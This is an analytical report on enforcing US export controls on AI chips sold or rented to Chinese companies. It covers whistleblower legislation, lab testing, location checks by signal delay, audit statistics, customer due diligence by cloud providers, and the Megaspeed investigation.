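The bill generally bars awards to some of the people best placed to know about remote access, including compliance staff, who read the contracts and ownership checks that could reveal a prohibited rental. Officers who handle a company's internal processes for legal violations could not collect awards for what they learned in that role. Neither could employees of an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits for the violator, which would probably include an export auditor's staff. A salesperson who negotiated a prohibited rental could still claim an award.

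Under one exception, a compliance officer could report a violation internally, wait 120 days and then claim an award for taking it to BIS. Another applies if the person reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation. A third covers conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", which fits fraud against investors better than an illegal rental that is profitable for everyone involved.

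BIS would have to set up a secure website for reports within 120 days of the law taking effect. People could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, though BIS could require a name before paying. Within 60 days of receiving a report, BIS would have to decide whether it was credible and, if so, open an investigation. Under the Senate version, whistleblowers would get an update at least every 90 days. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), a press release from Senator Warner's office, gives the interval as 30 days, but that figure comes from an earlier text of the bill.

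A whistleblower whose employer retaliated could sue in an American federal court and win reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. These protections would most help employees of companies with operations in the United States. A technician in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, might find it hard to enforce an American judgment against a local employer, and would have more reason to rely on anonymity.

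The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and no House floor vote had been reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 20 May. WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the Senate version as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning that the House has received it but not sent it to a committee. In July, a news item posted by Senator Banks's office, *Tech* (2026), named three chip bills that the Senate expected to add to the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act but not the whistleblower bill.

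Some export whistleblowers can already get awards from the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which rewards reports of money laundering and sanctions violations. BIS has encouraged people to use that programme when illegal exports are connected with such offences. But FinCEN can pay only after the Treasury or Justice Department takes action, and a civil penalty from BIS alone does not count, according to IAPS. If a Chinese company rented chips openly and paid by ordinary bank transfer, there might be no money laundering or sanctions case for FinCEN to pursue.

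### Private lawsuits on the government's behalf

Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a whistleblower would depend on BIS to pursue the case. In a qui tam lawsuit, a private person instead sues the violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered. Grunewald and Fist recommended in 2025 that Congress allow such suits for export violations alongside a whistleblower programme. Neither version of the Act would allow them.

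Their model was the False Claims Act of 1863, which deals with fraud against the government. Export Compliance Daily reported that qui tam suits made up about 70 percent of cases under the Act in 2022 and brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered. A company that sells chips to a prohibited buyer usually takes no money from the government and owes it none, so the Act would not cover most chip cases and Congress would have to create a separate right to sue.

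Under the existing law, the plaintiff files the complaint in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the plaintiff can continue alone. An export version could work the same way. Unlike an auditor, the plaintiff could ask the court to make the defendant hand over documents once the civil case got past its early stages, and these could include rental contracts. But the plaintiff would need enough evidence to start the case, and an American court may not have power over a data centre operator with no business in the United States.

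In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the qui tam provisions of the False Claims Act were unconstitutional because the plaintiffs acted as government officers without a proper appointment. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). It sent the case back for the judge to consider whether such suits take away executive power that the Constitution gives to the president. Challenges were also pending in two other appeals courts, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The argument about the president's powers could be stronger against private export suits, which might interfere with foreign policy.

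### Laboratory tests for chips sold to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires a private check for some sales to China. Its January 2026 policy, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 and makes an independent laboratory test a condition of case-by-case review. The laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States, but it can test a representative sample it chooses instead of every chip.

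The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter's application describes. To qualify for the policy, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within these limits, but the B200 is not.

BIS also set conditions to keep the laboratory independent. Its headquarters must be in the United States, and no company from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export except its testing fee. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another laboratory, so they have a reason to choose one BIS trusts.

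The Chinese buyer is responsible for screening remote users. The exporter must get a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and send it to BIS. If the buyer plans to rent out raw computing power, the exporter must also list the intended customers from China, Russia and six other places, including those whose ultimate parent is there. The exporter gets these names from the buyer or another party to the sale. It must verify, through the buyer if necessary, that these customers will not transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

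BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of what exporters certify, using whatever methods it considered appropriate. But the policy requires an independent firm to check only the chips, not the list of remote users. This may be partly because a laboratory can test a chip before it leaves the country, whereas the buyer may sign up new customers for years afterwards.

Outsiders rarely see what exporters and buyers have told BIS, because licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Such releases could help private enforcement when they show who is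 supposed to be using the chips, since an insider could compare that with who is actually using them.

### Easier exports for more secure chips

A scheme can also reward companies for making violations harder to commit. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga proposed looser export limits for chips with built-in security features. He started from a licence exception that let a company in a partly restricted country import up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year. In countries with a higher risk of smuggling, he would have cut the limit to 200 for ordinary chips and kept it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate from BIS. The exception was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which has been repealed, but BIS could attach the same reward to another exception.

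The chip maker would pay to develop the features and would gain from selling more chips. BIS would have to judge whether the features worked, and could revoke the certificate if they turned out not to. Burga acknowledged that BIS might lack the money and expertise to do this, so he would require chip makers to prove that the features work and have BIS get technical help from other agencies. He thought checks of a chip's rough location could begin soon, using functions that advanced chips already have. He also suggested features that could detect or limit prohibited uses, but some of these might need years of research.

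Burga's main precedent is a 2016 rule change in which BIS exempted sensitive data sent abroad from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet that standard. But the cloud providers could apply the encryption themselves, whereas a chip maker would have to build a feature that kept working in someone else's building, where the owner might want to disable it.

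### The case for private enforcement

Advocates of these schemes start from BIS's limited budget and staff. The number of official inspections depends on what Congress provides, and chip exports can grow much faster than that funding. Aarne and Grunewald propose that importers pay for auditing in proportion to the chips they buy. They estimate the cost at about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or roughly 0.005 percent of the purchase price. That estimate covers checking whether chips are still where they should be, but reading rental contracts and tracing customers' owners would cost extra.

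They also expect competition to improve the methods. An auditor that found a cheaper way to detect missing chips could charge less or earn more, while BIS would only have to decide whether the method met its standards. This argument is most convincing for verifying the chips' location, where BIS can define success fairly easily and send its own inspector to check a result. If BIS cannot tell a thorough search for hidden customers from a superficial one, auditors will have less reason to compete on thoroughness.

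Whistleblower awards can reach people who already know the facts. An account manager at a data centre may know that a customer in Singapore is renting on behalf of a company in Beijing. IAPS argues that awards would bring BIS more and better leads, since insiders can supply documents and explain them. Such evidence would matter under the November rule, which requires BIS to prove what an exporter knew at the time of shipment.

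Advocates also say that the whistleblower programme would cost the public little because fines would pay for it. Grunewald argued that BIS already collected enough in penalties, a median of $13 million a year since 1996 after adjusting for inflation, to start the programme within a year or two. But under the U.S. Senate's version, a fine would go into the programme's fund only if the case depended on a whistleblower's information or began because of it, so most of the existing revenue might not count. Until the fund received its first deposits, BIS would have to pay the programme's expenses, including reviewing reports, from its existing budget.

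BIS could spend some of the fund on general enforcement after paying all outstanding awards. IAPS, which supports the bill, warned that this would give the agency a reason to seek unjust penalties to raise revenue. It recommended limiting the fund to awards and the programme's core functions, but the version the Senate passed still allows the broader spending.

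## Why counting chips is easier than detecting remote use

The figures from advocates of export auditing that make it look like a bargain are for finding missing chips. They don't apply to finding prohibited rentals, which leave every chip in place.

### How many visits it takes to find missing chips

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted. Sites with more chips would need more frequent visits. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year, or about 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price, which implies a price of $50,000 per chip. That works out to about $3,000 per visit, which seems low for a trip to a foreign data centre, but if each visit cost ten times as much, the total would still be only 0.05 percent of the purchase price.

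The 95 percent comes from a standard formula for events that happen at random times. If auditors make an average of three random visits to each site in six months, some sites will get five visits and a few will get none. The probability that a given site gets none is e^(−3), or about 0.05 (e is a mathematical constant, roughly 2.718). The probability of at least one visit is therefore

1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95

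Seventy inspections a month add up to 420 in six months, enough to visit 140 sites three times each. If every site had the same number of chips, each would have about 7,000. Visiting every site once per period on a random date would be cheaper, but after the visit the owner would know that no auditor was coming back until the next period.

The formula assumes that a visit always exposes missing chips, which requires the inspector to have a list of the chips that should be in the building. BIS knows quantities and buyers from licence applications and export filings, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that these show cumulative shipments rather than current stock. The ordinary recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS does require them, along with half-yearly reports, from data centres in its Validated End-User programme,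 and could extend the requirement to other data centres.

Smugglers may also leave decoys for inspectors to count. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved replacing the missing servers with non-working replicas that had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using a cryptographic key built into the hardware.

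Inspectors could test a random sample of the servers. If a tenth of the servers in a large hall are dummies, an inspector who tests 29 at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one dummy. The chance of picking none is 0.9 to the 29th power, or about 0.05. If half are dummies, five tests are enough.

BIS could also require owners to send in chips for inspection, through what Avellar and Grunewald call random return requests. BIS would name a serial number, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. Occasionally removing a chip should not disrupt a data centre much, since data centres already have to replace chips that fail. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 advanced chips a year.

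### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

A chip's location can also be checked without a visit, by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, exchanges a short message with the chip. The chip uses its built-in key to prove that the reply comes from it, and the landmark times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time puts a limit on the distance:

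maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor responds to a landmark server in Singapore within one millisecond, it is at most 100 kilometres away and cannot be in China.

Delay checks are much less precise than GPS, which is usually accurate to within 100 metres. Brass and Aarne put the precision of delay checks at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the details. But GPS signals may not reach inside a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. In tests described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a delay check located a B200 chip to within 79 kilometres with many landmarks nearby. It located an older V100, whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away, to within 298 kilometres.

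A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away, because the owner can always add delay. Landmarks therefore have to be close to where the chips are supposed to be. Making a distant chip appear close is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed lines could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This can fool a system that infers distance from ordinary internet traffic, which takes detours and waits in queues, but not one that calculates the maximum distance from the speed of light. An adversary could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements, or unplug the chip. Burga argues that going offline would itself alert BIS, since the chip would stop confirming that it was outside China. But chips in transit or in a warehouse are offline too, so the method cannot detect diversion before installation.

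Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster acknowledged that Nvidia had put nothing in writing. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding a group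 of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Burga considers it an advantage that a delay check discloses no private data. The chip reports nothing about its user or the program it is running. A chip in Johor would therefore pass the check whether it was training a model for a company in Hangzhou or one in Frankfurt.

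Avellar and Grunewald's ratings follow the same pattern. They rate on-site inspections, random return requests and delay checks as highly effective, meaning that even a well-resourced, state-linked adversary would find them difficult to evade. They rate checks on customers' identity and ownership as medium, because a sophisticated adversary could get around them. They also rate audits of how much computing a provider has supplied to each customer as medium, and comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business as low. These ratings are judgements, not experimental results. "High" seems generous for delay checks, given the ways of evading them that Avellar and Grunewald describe, but the gap between checking locations and checking purposes is large enough that some disagreement about individual ratings would not close it.

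### What nobody has counted yet

Although chips are easy to count, estimates of how many have been smuggled into China vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a tenth of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI, though the paper's range is 1 to 40 percent.

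Grunewald and Fist got these figures by extrapolating from known cases with a statistical model. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

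Shipping documents give a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or fewer than 300 chips at $50,000 each. C4ADS said its findings almost certainly understated the volume, since it had six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. The figure is therefore a minimum and can't be used to confirm or refute an estimate in the hundreds of thousands.

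The range is so wide largely because few people have looked. Grunewald and Fist note that chip companies have an incentive to do only the minimum checks the law requires, while BIS has little capacity to collect its own evidence. An audit programme could narrow the range within months, because every missing chip has a serial number and an expected location. It would be much harder to narrow the range of estimates for rented computing by inspecting hardware, because rented chips are where they are supposed to be.

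### Why a visit reveals less about remote use

The argument that detecting remote use is harder than counting chips has four premises: a rented chip looks like any other, access can change in minutes, the operator supplies the records, and whether a violation has occurred depends on a link to a company elsewhere. All are broadly right, but each has exceptions that affect how much an auditor could achieve.

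A cabinet of B200 chips looks the same whoever is renting it, but auditors could learn more by measuring what the machines do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, has suggested such measurements for verifying international agreements. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors with temporary access to a data centre's sample workloads could learn which patterns of power use and network traffic indicate harmless work, then monitor the site from outside.

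This could help enforce a rule about what kind of computing is allowed. For instance, it might help check whether a customer claiming the November rule's exemption for recommender systems is really training a language model. But the rule's main test is who the customer is, and a German company's training run can draw the same power as a Chinese company's. MIRI also cautions that indirect methods are hard to make robust against someone trying to defeat them.

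An owner who has sent 5,000 chips to China can't get them back before an unannounced inspection, but an operator can open or close a customer's account from a keyboard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing the use of computing over time. But an auditor who visits sees only what is happening that day. A Chinese company that rents 400 B200s for one week exceeds the rule's threshold, yet with an average of three random visits in six months, the chance that an auditor comes during that week is about 11 percent.

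Large rentals are easier to catch than this example suggests. Chinese customers have often reserved capacity for five to seven years, so a random visit would almost certainly fall within the contract. The operator could suspend the customer's access during the visit, but the contract and the payments would continue. The timing problem is therefore most serious for short rentals and for customers that move between providers.

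An auditor could review activity between visits by requesting six months of contracts, bills and access logs. But the operator would supply those records, and an operator with an unlicensed Chinese customer has a reason to leave some out. Guidance on export audits published by NYU advises auditors to consider who supplies their information and what pressures might make it unreliable.

Counting chips has a similar problem, since the inspector starts from an inventory that the owner may have written. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip owner. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a much broader range of information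 about each country.

An auditor counting chips can usually find a second record to check against. Nvidia or the server maker knows how many units it shipped, and the auditor can compare that number with the hardware in the building. A data centre that reported 4,000 chips after receiving 5,000 would have to explain the difference. Manufacturers have no similar list of who rents the chips. The operator's customers, their resellers and their banks hold the records that could expose a false report, but an auditor hired by the data centre has no right to see them.

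Even complete records from the operator may not show whether a rental needs a licence, because they may not identify the customer's owner. Suppose a Beijing company buys a Singaporean company that rents 1,000 B200s in Johor. The rental may need a licence from that day, although the same engineers are still running the same programs on the same chips. The auditor would have to learn about the change of ownership from a source outside the data centre.

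Audits are likely to catch careless or brazen violations, because few Chinese companies have the money and skill to train the most advanced models, and those companies are well known in the industry. An auditor who saw ByteDance's name on a contract would hardly need to investigate its ownership. Journalists found out about ByteDance's plans in Malaysia without any power to inspect the site. But the rentals they uncovered generally needed no licence at the time, so the companies had little reason to conceal them. A company that wants to continue without a licence now has a reason to rent through an intermediary, which would keep its name off the data centre's contract.

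### How a lower chance of recognition changes the arithmetic

The 95 percent estimate assumes that an auditor who visits the right site will notice the violation. For prohibited rentals, a more general formula is needed. Let q be the probability that one visit to a violating site recognises the violation. With an average of three visits, the average number of successful visits is 3q, and the probability of at least one is

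1 − e^(−3q)

If q is 1, the result is 95 percent, as before. It falls to 26 percent if q is 0.1 and to 14 percent if q is 0.05. These values of q are illustrative assumptions and do not come from any trial of auditors.

Ten times as many visits, an average of 30 per site in six months, would restore the probability to 95 percent if q is 0.1. At Aarne and Grunewald's estimated cost per visit, this would cost $25 million a year for every million chips, or 0.05 percent of their price. Reading contracts would make each visit more expensive, but the cost could rise a lot and still be small compared with the $50 billion price of the chips.

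The remedy works only if the auditors' failures are independent of one another. They might be at a careless operator. If the operator has 200 contracts, one of them with a Chinese company, and each auditor reads 20 at random, every visit has a new 10 percent chance of finding it. But the failures are not independent if the Chinese company rents through a Singaporean firm with convincing papers and a director who answers questions well, because every auditor will see the same papers.

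An average of q = 0.1 could mean that every violator runs a 10 percent risk at each visit. It could also mean that a tenth of violators are so careless that any auditor would catch them, while the rest have arrangements that no visit would expose. The results of a single round of visits would look the same in both cases, but additional visits would catch more violators only in the first.

| Assumption about violators | Detected with 3 visits on average | Detected with 30 visits on average |
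|---|---|---|
| Every visit recognises the violation | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| Each visit has an independent 10% chance | 26% | 95% |
| Each visit has an independent 5% chance | 14% | 78% |
| Any visit exposes a tenth of violators, no visit exposes the others | 9.5% | 10% |

In the last row, 27 extra visits per site make almost no difference. Real violators are probably a mixture of the careless and the well prepared. Those who stand to gain more from a rental can spend more on preparing for the auditor, so repeated visits may well miss the largest violations.

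The same problem can occur when auditors count chips, since a replica server with a good label could fool every inspector who checks only labels. But inspectors can use a different test, such as requiring the chip to authenticate itself, and the replica will fail it however good the label is. The equivalent test for a hidden customer would be to look for evidence outside the operator's files, perhaps from an employee who knows about the arrangement.

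### False alarms

An auditor can catch more prohibited rentals by being more suspicious, for example by flagging every customer that was founded recently, has a Chinese director or pays through a third party. But many lawful customers also fit this description.

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 data centres and 20 of them (2 percent) are violating the rule. The auditors flag 80 percent of the violators and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others.

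| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not violating | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags are right, or about one in seven. The auditors' error rates are not especially bad, but lawful data centres outnumber violators by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on lawful centres produces more mistaken flags than there are violators.

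False alarms about missing chips are usually easy to resolve. If an auditor counts 4,990 chips instead of 5,000, the owner can show that ten are out for repair, and the auditor can check their serial numbers. Clearing a customer takes more work, because someone has to trace its owners and perhaps find out who it is working for. BIS would have to do that for 98 lawful data centres to find 16 violators.

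If a second check of the flagged sites had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 violators and about 10 of the 98 sites flagged by mistake. More than half of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the second check would miss three more violators. A second auditor who read the same files, however, would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, both the false flags and the missed violators.

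### Chipmaking machines as a test case

If remote use is hard to detect simply because it is a kind of use, other restrictions on use should be just as hard to enforce. Chipmaking machines are a good test of this, since a factory can misuse them without moving them. Aarne and Grunewald cite reports that Chinese factories have used machines bought lawfully for older kinds of chip to make advanced chips, which the rules prohibit but a location check would not detect.

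An auditor inside a chip factory would have more evidence to examine than one in a data centre. An engineer could inspect the unfinished wafers (the discs of silicon on which chips are made), the machine settings and the other equipment on the production line. Outside the factory, anyone who obtains a finished chip can study its structure under a microscope. A factory also can't switch a production line to another kind of chip in the few minutes it takes to close a cloud account. Inspecting production requires more expertise than counting chips, and a machine that can serve both permitted and prohibited production would not be proof by itself. But prohibited production leaves physical traces that an expert can find, while the product of a prohibited rental may be a file that the customer downloads and the operator never sees.

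How hard it is to detect a use depends on what traces it leaves and who holds them, so an auditor could reasonably take on end-use checks for chipmaking machines, as Aarne and Grunewald propose, but not for rented computing. The main obstacle to checking the machines may be getting into the factory. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit BIS's own investigations in China, and a private American auditor might get no more access.

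In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle allegations that they had reexported chipmaking equipment to a restricted Chinese company without the required licence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials*. The penalty was one of BIS's largest for such equipment. BIS needed to know who had received the machines and whether there was a licence, and it could establish both without inspecting the production line or knowing what the factory had produced.

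## Finding out who the customer is

When someone rents a chip, the cloud provider is usually the first party that could find out who the customer is. Banks do similar work through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it.

### What a cloud provider knows

A provider's contract names a company, a number of chips and a period, and its billing system records which account pays. When a company signs up, it normally provides proof of incorporation and the names of its directors. The provider can then record each login and its internet address, which gives a rough location. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* recommends keeping logs of who used the system, when and from where, partly because investigators may ask for them.

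Login locations are limited evidence of whether a rental needs a licence, because the November rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. An engineer in a German carmaker's Shanghai office logs in from China, even though the company is headquartered in Germany. If a Beijing company rents chips through its Singapore subsidiary, the logins may come from Singapore, but the rental may still need a licence. Users can also disguise their location by routing their traffic through another country.

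These records may not show who owns the customer, whether it is buying for someone else, or to whom it resells. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on Amazon cloud servers with A100 and H100 chips through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a data centre contractor's summary of press reports. Amazon's sales records may therefore have contained only the intermediary's name. The sum was far below the threshold in the November rule, but a larger customer could buy in the same way.

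### A KYC check, step by step

The provider first confirms that the customer exists, usually by looking it up in a company register. Registration shows that someone filed the right forms, but not that the company does any business at its address. Swiftdata is the parent of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation in the United States. In November 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) reported that an interior design firm occupied Swiftdata's registered address. The design firm had been there for four years, according to AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed, once led by Jensen Huang's alleged lover Alice Huang* (2026). Companies often register at an address where they do not work, so this proves nothing illegal, but a provider that relied on the register would not have known that another firm was there.

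The next step is name screening, in which software compares the names of the company, its directors and its known owners with government lists such as the Entity List. The software can miss a name that has changed or that has several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and BIS now lists the old name as an alias.

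Timing is a bigger problem for screening. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, about two years after the Commerce Department began investigating it. Searching the list for Megaspeed before then would have found nothing. The November rule also covers companies that are not on any list, so finding no match does not show that a rental is allowed.

The provider then traces the customer's ownership by finding its shareholders in the register, looking up any that are companies, and repeating the search until it reaches a company with no parent. Morrison Foerster points out that American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a customer counts as Chinese if the chain ends there. The search can fail if a register is closed to the public or the listed shareholder holds the shares for someone else. Avellar and Grunewald think specialised software that combines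 corporate filings from many countries can often uncover concealed owners.

Shareholdings also don't show every kind of influence. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex could claim the assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. This made Apex a secured creditor of Speedmatrix rather than its parent company, so someone tracing only shareholders would have missed the connection. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found the agreement in corporate records.

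Last, the provider has to judge whether the customer is buying for itself. It can compare the size of the order with the customer's business, ask what the computing is for and check that the payer is the company that signed the contract. Morrison Foerster lists payments from unrelated companies and recently formed buyers among the warning signs. Some alleged chip smugglers would have failed a simple check. Prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it allegedly exported. Another alleged front company, Janford Realtor, had a name that suggests a real estate business. A buyer that plans further ahead can avoid these signs by using an established business with a plausible need for computing.

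### One rental seen by four parties

Suppose an operator in Johor owns 5,000 B200 chips and leases 1,000 of them to a Malaysian reseller. The reseller rents 400 of those to a Singapore company owned by a Hong Kong holding company, which is owned by a company in Hangzhou. The 400 chips have a TPP of about 14.4 million, above the rule's threshold of 12 million. The reseller's other customers are all Malaysian.

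| | Has in its own records | Could find out by asking | Would probably still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | The operator's identity, the number and model of chips | The operator's planned customers at the time of sale | Customers that sign up after shipment |
| Data centre operator | The lease of 1,000 chips, the reseller's payments, network traffic | The reseller's customers, if the lease gives it that right | The Singapore company's owners, unless it traces them itself |
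| Reseller | The Singapore company's contract, its bank account, the 400 chips | The shareholders in Singapore and Hong Kong | Any owner behind a nominee, rentals from other providers |
| Outside auditor | A count of 5,000 chips, the operator's lease with the reseller | The reseller's files, if the reseller agrees or a contract requires it | The name of the company to investigate |

If the Singapore company signs up six months after the chips arrive, there may have been nothing for the exporter to discover when it shipped them. Responsibility then shifts to the operator, because a change of use counts as a transfer. But the operator sees a Malaysian tenant that pays on time. An auditor hired by the operator could confirm that no chips are missing, read the lease and still have no reason to look up the Singapore company.

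The reseller is the only one of the four that has both the customer's name and the number of chips. In this example, it could find the Hangzhou parent by searching two registers, perhaps in an afternoon. If a Singaporean nominee held the shares for the Hangzhou company, the same search would end at the nominee, and the reseller would need bank records or an employee willing to talk to get further.

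Much of the difficulty for the operator and the auditor comes from the terms of the lease, which the operator can change. The operator could require the reseller to identify any customer above a certain size, keep ownership records and open them to inspection. Morrison Foerster recommends audit rights and grounds for suspending or ending service. BIS could make such clauses a condition of the licences now needed to ship chips to Malaysia. The clauses would help most when the reseller is honest but has never had to ask who its customers are, and much less when it knows what its customer is hiding.

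### Megaspeed's contracts

Megaspeed has a similar chain of companies, but its contracts are far larger. Internal records that Reuters reviewed contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure sales.

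Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for Blackwell equipment, under an agreement running to March 2028. Another entry, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Even if those are 4-bit operations, the lowest precision in common use, that is roughly 179 million TPP, about fifteen times the new threshold.

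Speedmatrix recorded large orders with its supplier Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur. One order, for $547 million, was for 2,248 servers with H200 chips. An agreement with Apex also involves 2,248 "computing modules", so they may be the same machines. The matching numbers could give an investigator a lead, but they don't prove that the servers arrived or that Alibaba used them.

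Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and runs them in rented data centres. The building's owner may therefore be only a landlord, which can see how much electricity its tenant draws but has no contract with the people using the chips. The records also include about $300 million in cloud agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, so the Malaysian subsidiary's immediate customer in those cases was a sister company.

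Reuters had access to records that an outside auditor would rarely see, but it could not establish who used all the equipment, which deals the parties carried out or whether they had obtained any licences they needed. According to The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* (2026), the records do not show hardware reaching China or disclose whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely.

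The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Speedmatrix's largest listed order from Aivres, $804 million for 249 Blackwell modules, is dated July 2025, the month after Nvidia's decision. Reuters could not confirm deliveries, so the order may never have been filled, but its date suggests that one seller's refusal doesn't necessarily stop a buyer from dealing with others.

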